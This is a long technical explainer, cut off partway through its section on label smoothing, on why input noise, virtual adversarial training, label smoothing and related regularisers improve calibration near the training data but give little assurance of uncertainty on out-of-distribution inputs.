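# Why input noise, mixup and label smoothing improve generalisation but not uncertainty far from the data

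## The argument and the ways uncertainty is tested

Input noise, virtual adversarial training, mixup, label smoothing and entropy penalties are regularisers, which are changes to a neural network's training data, labels or objective meant to improve its performance on new data. They add little computation and often make the network more accurate. Whether they also make its uncertainty more trustworthy depends a good deal on how far the new data lie from the training data.

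In a passage on related work, *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) lists all five regularisers and describes their aim as "generalization from finite data within the training distribution", or interpolation. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, such as one hospital's scanners or the photographs that people posted to one website. The paper's own aim was good uncertainty estimates outside the training distribution, or extrapolation. To achieve this, it introduces the noise contrastive prior, an extra training term that encourages a wide predictive distribution at noise-perturbed inputs.

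This is a claim about what the methods are meant to do, and the paper's experiments did not test it. They compared networks with and without the new prior on regression tasks (predicting a number, such as the delay of a flight), but did not compare the prior with mixup, label smoothing or the other methods. Read narrowly, the claim is hard to dispute, since people usually use these methods to improve accuracy on new data. A stronger reading is that the methods do nothing for uncertainty away from the training data. That would have to be tested, because a training method can have side effects, good or bad.

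Input noise adds a small random perturbation to each training input and keeps the label unchanged. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) finds the small step away from an input that most changes the network's predicted distribution, and penalises that change. Mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of inputs and averages their labels with the same weights. Label smoothing replaces the all-or-nothing label ("certainly a dog") with a mixture of that label and an even spread over all classes. An entropy penalty adds a term to the training objective that favours spread-out predictions on the training inputs.

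### Training, confidence and overfitting

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and produces one raw score for each class it can name. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence, here 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87. The probabilities always add up to one over the network's classes, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to no class.

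Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, in many small steps. Each step lowers a loss, which measures how badly the current predictions fit the labels. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the n training examples:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here θ stands for the weights, x_i for an input and y_i for its label. If the correct class in the example above is the one with the highest logit, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14, although the answer was already right. The loss therefore keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the network has every training label correct. The sum runs only over training examples, so it has no term for an input unlike any of them.

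Developers want low loss on new data, which low training loss does not guarantee. A network overfits when it fits the accidents of its particular training sample, so that its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new data rises. This can happen even as the network makes fewer mistakes. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the loss on test images got worse while the error rate on the same images improved from 29% to 27%, because the network was overfitting in the probabilities it assigned. A regulariser that limits this overfitting can therefore make the network's confidence match its accuracy more closely on familiar data, whether or not accuracy also improves.

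### Missing knowledge and noise in the outcome

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, and Hafner and colleagues use the standard names for them. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge, which enough observations in the right places would remove. Aleatoric noise is randomness in the outcome that remains however many observations one collects.

The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate the noise with a table measured ten times with a ruler. The readings differ slightly because the eye and the markings never line up perfectly, and an eleventh reading will be just as noisy. The notes illustrate missing knowledge with a training set of one hundred dogs and a single cat. A network trained on it does poorly with cats, and more photographs of cats would fix this.

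A softmax probability does not distinguish epistemic uncertainty from noise. A probability of 0.5 each for "cat" and "dog" could come from a photograph so dark that no expert could decide, or from an animal unlike anything in the training set. Hafner and colleagues worked mainly on active learning, where a program chooses which data point a person should label next. The difference matters a lot there, because a label for the dark photograph would teach the network very little. The useful points have high epistemic uncertainty and low noise.

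Far from the data, uncertainty should come mainly from missing knowledge. Label smoothing and entropy penalties spread out the predictions on training inputs, where there are many examples and the least knowledge is missing. This is a reason to suspect that the stronger reading of Hafner and colleagues' claim is correct, but it does not prove it.

### Calibration, rejection and detection

"Good uncertainty" can mean at least three things, and researchers measure them differently.

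A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Formally, P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. This probability is defined for a particular source of data, so a network that is calibrated on one source can be badly calibrated on another.

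The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero.

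In selective classification, a system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise declines, perhaps passing the case to a person. Its performance is measured by coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. The idea is decades old, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be among the network's top five guesses for at least 98% of accepted images, at almost 60% coverage. Such guarantees depend on later inputs coming from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

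Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling inputs from outside the training distribution, usually inputs of unseen classes, from familiar ones by means of a score. Confidence is the simplest score. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a convenient reading as a probability. Draw one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random, and let S_in and S_out be their scores, higher meaning more familiar:

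AUROC = P(S_in > S_out) + ½ P(S_in = S_out)

A value of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a network is far too confident on meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence on the noise was 91%, but the AUROC for telling digits from noise was still 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. The 91% is badly misleading if taken at face value, but someone who knew the typical score of a real digit could still filter out most of the noise.

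An invented example shows how results on these measures can differ. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is tested on ten new photographs of cats and dogs. It gives confidence 0.8 to five of them and gets four right. It gives confidence 0.6 to the other five and gets three right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the ECE is zero. Rejection also works. With a threshold of 0.7, the network answers only the first five photographs and gets one wrong, so the error rate drops from 30% to 20% at 50% coverage.

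Suppose the network is now given ten photographs of bicycles. It can only answer "cat" or "dog", and it again gives five answers a confidence of 0.8 and five a confidence of 0.6. Every answer is wrong, with an average confidence of 0.7. Pairing each animal with each bicycle makes 100 pairs. The animal has the higher score in 25, the bicycle has the higher score in 25, and 50 are ties, so the AUROC is 50%. Across all twenty photographs, ten answers pass the 0.7 threshold, and six of them are wrong. Measuring calibration on cats and dogs, however carefully, would not have revealed these failures.

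Calibration can also change on familiar data while ranking stays the same. Suppose we change the same network's confidences from 0.8 to 0.99 and from 0.6 to 0.98. The ECE rises to 0.285, but the order is unchanged, so a suitably adjusted threshold still accepts the same five photographs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves selection unchanged. On CIFAR-100, they also tried temperature scaling, a popular fix that divides all logits by one constant and can reorder inputs slightly. It lowered the ECE but left the shortfall in selective accuracy largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which really does reorder predictions, reduced the shortfall most. So a better ECE after label smoothing or mixup is not by itself evidence that the network's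 scores separate its mistakes from its correct predictions any better.

Comparing regularisers by AUROC can also mislead, because each one produces a different network with its own set of errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a method which makes a classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, and so get a higher AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve instead, which is the error rate among accepted inputs averaged over all thresholds. Extra errors and poor ranking both increase this area. In their large comparison of confidence scores, plain softmax confidence performed best overall, so it is a reasonable score for judging the five regularisers.

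### Four conditions for a test

Jaeger and colleagues sort image classifiers' errors by cause: errors on data from the same source as the training data, errors under covariate shift, and errors on classes missing from the training data. Theorists also study how confidence changes as inputs move away from the training data without limit.

| Condition | Example for a cat-or-dog classifier | What one would want | Usual measure |
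|---|---|---|---|
| New data from the same source | More photographs from the same collection | Confidence that matches accuracy | Accuracy, ECE, selective accuracy |
| Covariate shift | Cats and dogs at night, or through a blurred lens | Right answers where possible, and confidence that falls as accuracy falls | The same measures, at rising severity |
| Inputs of unseen classes | A bicycle | Lower confidence than for cats and dogs | AUROC |
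| Inputs at unbounded distance | Pixel values multiplied by an ever larger number | Confidence that sinks towards an even guess | A mathematical limit |

"Distribution shift" covers covariate shift, unseen classes and inputs at unbounded distance from the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), between training and test, while the distribution of labels given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a blurred photo of a dog should still be labelled as a dog. Jaeger and colleagues also count dog breeds missing from the training data as covariate shift, because a correct answer still exists. If the classifier has no class for bicycles, a photo of one has no correct answer, and accuracy and calibration are mostly no longer useful measures.

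Unseen classes vary in difficulty. For a network that tells apes from bears, Jaeger and colleagues contrast a meerkat, which is at least an animal, with a photograph of a house number. Even the house number is not far away in the sense of the last condition. Ordinary images have pixel values within a fixed range, which bounds their distance from the training set, so even success on every photograph would not show what happens in the limit. The limit matters more for data without such bounds, such as readings from a faulty sensor.

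A method that improves uncertainty under one kind of change can worsen it under another. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and covariate shift as independent axes. A system might need to flag a bicycle as unknown, or to detect that night has fallen and that its performance on known objects may suffer. A detector that gives low scores to anything unusual could flag the bicycle, but it would also reject night-time images of cats that the network classifies correctly. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading detectors of the time relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily mistake shifted images of known classes for out-of-distribution data. Conversely, a regulariser that makes a network insensitive to blur and noise helps it under covariate shift, but may also make it insensitive to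 differences that distinguish the bicycle from known classes.

Good behaviour on familiar data does not automatically carry over to milder shifts either. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the corruption grew stronger, selective accuracy fell further below what an ideal ordering of the same predictions would give.

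### What "interpolation" means

Hafner and colleagues use "interpolation" to mean prediction on inputs that the training source could have produced. The word also has a geometric sense, which would make their claim quite different.

Geometrically, a new point is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch between the smallest and the largest. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this picture carries over poorly to high dimensions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to zero if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to one if there are more. As a rough guide, this threshold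 is about eleven trillion points at d = 100. CIFAR has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 dimensions.

Real data behave much the same. One experiment used a random subset of the 512 dimensions in which a network trained on ImageNet internally represents CIFAR images. With 10 dimensions, 92% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images; with 20 it was 21%, and with 30 it was none. The paper concludes that networks in use are practically always extrapolating, and that this doesn't prevent them from working well.

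Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be taken in a different space. He trained classifiers on digits and small photographs and compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the accuracy, and in the compressed space most test points did fall inside the hull. Both findings can hold at once. A gently curving thread of data may need only one number to describe it and yet wind through many dimensions, so that a new point on the thread lies outside the hull of the old ones until someone straightens the thread. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise judges both accounts probably right. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training points tracked accuracy better than membership of the hull did, which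 is nearer to what Hafner and colleagues had in mind. (A third usage, the "interpolation regime", only means that a network has reached zero loss on its training data.)

Mixup inputs and ordinary test images are outside the training data in different senses. Each mixup input is a weighted average of two training inputs, so it lies inside the convex hull, but the training source would almost never produce an image of half a cat laid over half a dog. Ordinary test images do come from the training source, but nearly all of them lie outside the hull. Mixup therefore does train the network on inputs outside the training distribution, though only in the gaps between examples, and input noise does so just around the examples. These methods differ from the noise contrastive prior, proposed by Hafner and colleagues, in the target they use for such inputs. Input noise keeps the original label and mixup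 blends two labels, whereas the noise contrastive prior trains the network to predict a wide distribution.

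## Input noise and virtual adversarial training

Training with input noise adds a new random perturbation to each input every time it is used. Because the network never trains on exactly the same input twice, it has a harder time fitting the accidental details of any one example. By the early 1990s researchers knew that this could improve performance on new data, and Matsuoka (1992) and An (1996) published two of the early analyses of why. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, pointed out an inconsistency in Matsuoka's expansion and found that a small amount of noise acts like a penalty on steep slopes at the training inputs. Later papers usually start from this result.

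### From noise to a slope penalty

Suppose a network has one output, f(x), and training minimises the squared error (f(x) − t)², where t is the target. Let e be a random noise vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance s². For small e, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e·∇f(x) + ½ eᵀ∇²f(x)e

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of f in each input direction, and ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how f curves. Subtracting t, squaring, and dropping everything beyond second order in e leaves

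(f(x + e) − t)² ≈ (f(x) − t)² + 2(f(x) − t)(e·∇f(x) + ½ eᵀ∇²f(x)e) + (e·∇f(x))²

Now average over the noise. The term e·∇f(x) averages to zero, and its square averages to s²|∇f(x)|². The average of eᵀ∇²f(x)e is s²Δf(x), where Δf(x) is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. So the average loss with noise is approximately

(f(x) − t)² + s²|∇f(x)|² + s²(f(x) − t)Δf(x)

A quick check is f(x) = x² with x = 1 and t = 0. For Gaussian noise, the exact average is 1 + 6s² + 3s⁴, and the formula gives 1 + 4s² + 2s². (Bishop's printed version gives the curvature term half this weight. The slip does no harm, because that term drops out of his final result.)

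The gradient term can only add to the loss, but the curvature term can have either sign because it depends on the residual f(x) − t. Bishop warned that training could decrease it without limit. However, the curvature term has little effect at the end of training. Squared error is lowest when f(x) equals the average target at x, and small noise shifts this optimum only by an amount of order s². Averaged over the targets at x, the residual is therefore of order s², which makes the curvature term of order s⁴, negligible beside the gradient term. Individual residuals can still be large, as long as they cancel on average. This argument requires small noise, plenty of data, and a network flexible enough to reach the average target.

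What remains is the original loss plus

s² ∫ |∇f(x)|² p(x) dx

where p(x) is the density of the training inputs. Tikhonov regularisation is the general practice of adding weighted squared derivatives of a function to the loss, so that smoother functions win. Bishop's penalty is the case with first derivatives only and with p(x) as the weight.

That weight matters a lot for uncertainty far from the data. Where there are no training inputs, p(x) is zero, so the loss does not penalise a steep slope or anything else the network does there.

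In a linear model, by contrast, input noise does change predictions far from the data. If f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere and there is no curvature, so the noisy loss is exactly (w·x − t)² + s²|w|², however large the noise. This is ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Making a linear function flatter at the data makes it flatter everywhere, whereas a flexible network can be flat at the training inputs and steep elsewhere.

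For a classifier with two classes, Bishop carried out the same expansion on the cross-entropy loss. Written in terms of the logit z(x), here the log-odds of one class, and the probability p that the network gives to this class, his penalty at each training input becomes

½ s² p(1 − p)|∇z(x)|²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the penalty for a given logit slope is about 25 times smaller at an input where the network is 99% confident than at one where it is 50% confident.

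One can also minimise the penalty directly, without noise. Bishop argued in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) that this explicit regularisation should be the method of choice for most practical applications. Training with noise is known to need many more passes over the examples to average the noise out.

### Hidden layers and larger noise

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to deep networks with Gaussian noise at the input and in every hidden layer. They followed the noise through the layers with Taylor expansions, averaged over it, and separated the result into a main term and a remainder. The main term is

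R = ½ Σ_k σ_k² · average of Tr(J_kᵀ H J_k)

where σ_k² is the noise variance at layer k, J_k is the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to that layer, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For squared error, H is the identity matrix, and R is Bishop's slope penalty summed over the layers. For cross-entropy, the diagonal of H holds the familiar factors p(1 − p), one per class.

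Camuto and colleagues found in experiments on six-layer networks that the main term outweighed the remainder from the start through the first hundred training steps. Networks that minimised R directly trained along almost the same path as networks with real noise. Both kinds of network learned functions with fewer rapid oscillations than ordinary training produced. Camuto and colleagues also report better calibration, but they did not test it far from the data, and R is again averaged only over training inputs.

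Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, dropped the assumption of small noise, at the price of a simpler network. They studied a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights F, so that training adjusts only the output weights w. Each training input comes with a number of noisy copies. As this number grows, training on the copies becomes equivalent to training on the clean inputs with a modified activation function and an extra penalty

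½ wᵀRw, with R = a FᵀF + b I

where I is the identity matrix and the constants a and b depend on the noise level and the activation function. This is a weighted form of ridge regression: it shrinks some combinations of output weights more than others. In simulations with noise as large as the inputs themselves, 180 copies per input came close to the limit. The result rests on a conjecture that Dhifallah and Lu checked by simulation but did not prove in general, and their test data came from the same source as the training data.

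### How virtual adversarial training works

Random noise has no preferred direction, but a network may barely respond to most small changes in a photograph and respond strongly to a particular one. Virtual adversarial training searches for the change that gets the strong response. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and described it more fully in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

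To compare two predictions, VAT uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

It is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. For each input x, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the network's current prediction at x and hold it fixed.
2. Search for the step r, no longer than a chosen radius ε, that makes the KL divergence between the predictions at x and x + r as large as possible.
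3. Add that divergence to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient α.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the total, treating r as fixed.

The search in step 2 has an awkward start. At r = 0 the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient there is zero too and gives no hint of where to go. The next term in the expansion does:

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

In this formula H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r. The worst step of length ε points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Computing all of H would be far too slow, since for a CIFAR image it is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix.

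Miyato and colleagues therefore used power iteration, which starts with a random direction d, replaces it with Hd, rescales it to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 1, each round multiplies the ratio of the first part to the second by ten. The program can find Hd without computing H itself by taking the gradient of the divergence after a tiny step along d and dividing by the length of the step. This takes one backward pass through the network.

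A single round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. With K rounds, a training step needs K + 2 backward passes, so the usual version takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) noted in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* that the approximation gives the same divergence for an eigenvector and its negative, although the true divergence may differ between them. Their version tries both and keeps the one with the larger divergence.

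The radius ε is the main setting to tune. When it is small, the penalty is about ½αε²λ₁, so changing α has the same effect as changing ε², and Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1. But the best radius on CIFAR-10 was large enough to produce images "on the verge of total corruption". A larger radius hurt accuracy, because the penalty then smoothed predictions over images that no longer resembled the data.

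### Learning from unlabelled images

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) developed from adversarial training, which looks for the small change to an input that most increases the loss on the correct label. VAT instead compares the network's predictions before and after the change, so it needs no label. This made it attractive for semi-supervised learning, where only a few training examples have labels.

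Miyato and colleagues used a toy problem to show how unlabelled examples help. It had eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones in two clusters on a plane. Early in training, the boundary between the predicted classes cut through the clusters. Points near the boundary had a high penalty because a small step would change their predicted class, so training moved the boundary into the gap between them. Kim and colleagues showed theoretically that, if the true boundary runs through regions with little data, a classifier that gets the labelled points right and keeps its predictions unchanged under small steps quickly approaches the best possible classifier as the number of labelled points grows.

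The results on photographs were the best published at the time but are now mainly of historical interest. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from street photographs.

| Training method | Test error, SVHN (1,000 labels) | Test error, CIFAR-10 (4,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps, small network | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| VAT, small network | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| VAT, large network | 5.77% | 14.18% |
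| VAT with entropy minimisation, large network | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| The same, with shifted and flipped copies of the images | 3.86% | 10.55% |

With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels the gains were smaller. Error went from 6.67% to 6.30% with random steps and to 5.81% with VAT.

Adding entropy minimisation to VAT gives the lowest errors in the table. This loss term is the average entropy of the predictions, −Σ_k p_k log p_k. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes and zero when the prediction is certain, so lowering it sharpens the predictions on every training image, labelled or not. Miyato and colleagues describe the effect as exaggerating the prediction. An entropy penalty adds the same quantity to the loss with the opposite sign, so the most accurate form of VAT raises confidence where an entropy penalty would lower it. These experiments measured error rates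 but not calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### Average and worst directions

The random steps in the table are a fairer comparison with VAT than ordinary input noise is, because they use the same KL penalty without the search. For a random step of length ε in d dimensions, the average penalty is about ½ε² times the sum of H's eigenvalues divided by d. VAT's penalty is ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue.

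With ten classes, H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because ten probabilities that add up to one can vary in only nine independent ways. A CIFAR image has d = 3,072, so almost all of a random step goes in directions that leave the prediction unchanged. At the same small radius, VAT's penalty is between about 340 and 3,072 times as large as the penalty for a random step.

One could compensate by weighting the random penalty more heavily or by averaging over more steps. Miyato and colleagues tried both on MNIST, using the best coefficient they could find and nine random steps at a time, but VAT still did better. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from taking the maximum.

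Both methods train the model only on small neighbourhoods of the inputs available in training, and for uncertainty this matters more than their differences. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, moves a CIFAR image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, while the distance from an all-black to an all-white image is about 55. The noise is also spread over thousands of directions, so the typical shift in any given direction, such as from a cat towards a bicycle, is only 0.1. VAT can take its whole step in one direction, but it chooses that direction by its effect on the prediction, and the step can't go beyond a set radius.

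### Why stability does not produce doubt

Even inside that neighbourhood, a penalty on changes in the prediction favours keeping whatever confidence the network has at the training image over becoming more cautious away from it. Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at a training image. If it gives the same probabilities at a perturbed copy, the KL penalty is zero. If it gives 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the penalty is 0.31.

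VAT can even favour a steeper and more confident classifier. For logistic regression, Miyato and colleagues showed in the first VAT paper that the penalty is roughly

½ ε² p(1 − p)|θ|²

where θ is the vector of weights and p the predicted probability. This has the same form as Bishop's penalty for input noise, since the slope of the logit is θ. Take one training point of class A at −1 and one of class B at +1, and a single weight w, so that the log-odds of class B are wx. With w = 1, the confidence at both points is 0.73, and p(1 − p)w² is about 0.20. As w grows, this quantity rises until w is about 2.4 and then falls. At w = 10 the confidence is above 0.9999 and the quantity is only 0.0045. The steep classifier has a lower cross-entropy loss and a lower penalty as well. The boundary at zero is very sharp, but there is no training point near it.

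Input noise with fixed labels behaves a little differently because noisy copies of the two classes can overlap. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the effect as a convolution, meaning that the network in effect learns the target function blurred by the noise. Suppose the noise in the same example is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and training uses unlimited noisy copies. The best possible classifier then gives class B a probability equal to class B's share of the copies at each x, so the log-odds are 2x.

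| Position x | Confidence of the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 0 (midway between the training points) | 0.50 |
| 1 (at a training point) | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.998 |
| 10 | more than 0.999999 |

Without noise, training would push the confidence at +1 ever closer to 1. With noise it stops at 0.88, which limits overconfidence and is one way noise can improve calibration. But noise lowers confidence only where copies of different classes land in the same place. Farther out, copies are rare, but nearly all of them come from the nearer training point, so the ideal confidence approaches 1. A real network will rarely be trained on a copy at x = 10, so its output there has to be extrapolated from what it learned closer in.

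However, when Miyato and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, the ordinary network often kept its original answer, while the VAT-trained one was more likely to change it. They considered this more natural behaviour, and it shows that VAT does not necessarily make a network give the same answer at every distance from an image. But they counted only the answers, not how confident the network was in them, and a changed answer can be just as confident as the original.

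Kim and colleagues used VAT's search with a different target. They moved inputs close to the boundary between classes, then trained the network to assign these "bad samples" to an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. Their aim was to speed up semi-supervised learning, but their loss explicitly lowers the scores of all the ordinary classes at a perturbed input, which makes it similar to the noise contrastive prior.

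### Calibration on corrupted images

If noise training works near the data, it should help with mildly damaged photographs. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021) tested this in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*. Their method minimises the usual loss plus the KL divergence between the predictions for a clean image and a noisy copy, with the noise strength drawn afresh each time between zero and a maximum. Penalising differences between predictions for two versions of an input is called consistency regularisation.

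The tests used standard sets of artificially corrupted images, with five levels of severity. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results for noise corruptions, as percentages, and leaves out Gaussian noise because the method trains on it. AugMix, a strong competing method, combines random edits such as rotation and shearing with its own consistency term.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | ECE, clean | ECE, noisy |
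|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8 | 30.6 | 7.0 | 31.5 |
| Input noise, labels kept | 67.8 | 65.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Noise consistency | 72.8 | 68.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| AugMix | 76.4 | 57.0 | 2.1 | 15.7 |

Both uses of noise greatly improved accuracy and calibration on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the consistency method cut the ECE on these images from 29.3% to 3.9%. Noisy images are a form of covariate shift, so an improvement this large is hard to reconcile with the view that such methods do nothing for uncertainty outside the training distribution.

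However, plain input noise lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images by eight points and made calibration on them worse. The remaining noise corruptions, such as the speckles of a bad sensor, also resemble the noise used in training. When Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis included blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, the benefit shrank. With the DenseNet-121 architecture on CIFAR-100, noise consistency lowered the calibration error over all corruptions from 28.6% to 19.2%, while AugMix lowered it to 2.7%. (These figures use a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them.) AugMix was better calibrated than noise consistency alone in three of the four combinations of dataset and architecture that they tested this way. They did not test images of unseen classes.

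### Margins and Lipschitz constraints

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) combines stability with a margin constraint by adding two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions for a clean image and for a copy with mild noise and blur. The second penalises any margin below 1, where the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit.

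On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer network, the ECE on ordinary test images fell from 24.6% to 3.1%, and accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.2%. Temperature scaling after training achieved most of the improvement in calibration with less computation, lowering the ordinary network's ECE to 3.4%. It lowered the new network's ECE to 2.7%. In an experiment with another architecture, the consistency term alone reduced the ECE more than the margin term alone, and the two together reduced it most. The margin term's smaller effect makes sense, because a margin penalty encourages a minimum level of confidence in the correct class.

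Khazem also tested corrupted images, but measured only accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 2.7 points for noise and 2.3 for blur, both of which were used in training, compared with 0.8 for weather effects and 1.3 for digital artefacts. Khazem therefore measured calibration only on familiar data, and did not test on unseen classes.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) limits the network's sensitivity directly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Dividing all logits by a temperature T also divides L by T, so the limit on sensitivity is closely connected to calibration. If L is too small, the network cannot be confident enough even where it should be. With L = 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63% and the ECE was 23%, entirely from underconfidence.

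Their algorithm adjusts L during training. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature that would best calibrate the network on a held-out set and divides L by it. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident, until the best temperature is 1. On CIFAR-10, that occurred at L of about 35. The network's ECE was 0.8%, compared with 4.7% for standard training, but its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 93.0%. Under worst-case perturbations of length 0.5, it still classified 43% of images correctly, while the network from standard training classified less than 1% correctly. Chiron and colleagues measured calibration only on clean images and left out-of-distribution detection to future work.

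Unlike noise and VAT, a Lipschitz constraint holds everywhere, including far from the data. But it limits only how fast the logits can change. With L = 35, the gap between two logits can grow by up to 49 per unit of distance, and with two classes a gap of 5 already gives more than 99% confidence. The constraint also limits how quickly confidence can fall. If the network strongly favours one class at a training image, the bound that protects this prediction from small perturbations also prevents the logits from evening out nearby.

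## Label smoothing and entropy penalties

Input noise and VAT perturb the training inputs and discourage the prediction from changing in response. Label smoothing and entropy penalties reduce the network's confidence directly, without changing the inputs. Because they involve only the predicted probabilities, they work equally well for images, speech and text.

### Smoothed labels

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper on image classifiers. An ordinary "one-hot" label gives probability 1 to the correct class y and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing replaces it with

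q_k = (1 − ε)·[k = y] + ε/K

where K is the number of classes, ε is the smoothing strength, and the bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Replacing each label, with probability ε, by a class drawn at random would produce the same labels on average.

The cross-entropy with a smoothed label splits into two parts:

−Σ_k q_k log p_k = (1 − ε)(−log p_y) + ε(−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k)

The second part is the average negative log-probability over all classes. Apart from a constant, it equals the KL divergence from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K, to the prediction p. So the loss is

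(1 − ε)(−log p_y) + ε KL(u ‖ p) + constant

or a reduced version of the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty for departing from an even spread.

With one-hot labels, the loss on a training example keeps falling as confidence in the correct class rises, so no finite logits minimise it. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) treats this as the key difference from training with logit penalties that give each example a finite optimum. Label smoothing also creates a finite optimum. The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to logit z_k is p_k − q_k, the predicted probability of class k minus its smoothed label. This is zero for every class exactly when the prediction equals the smoothed label.

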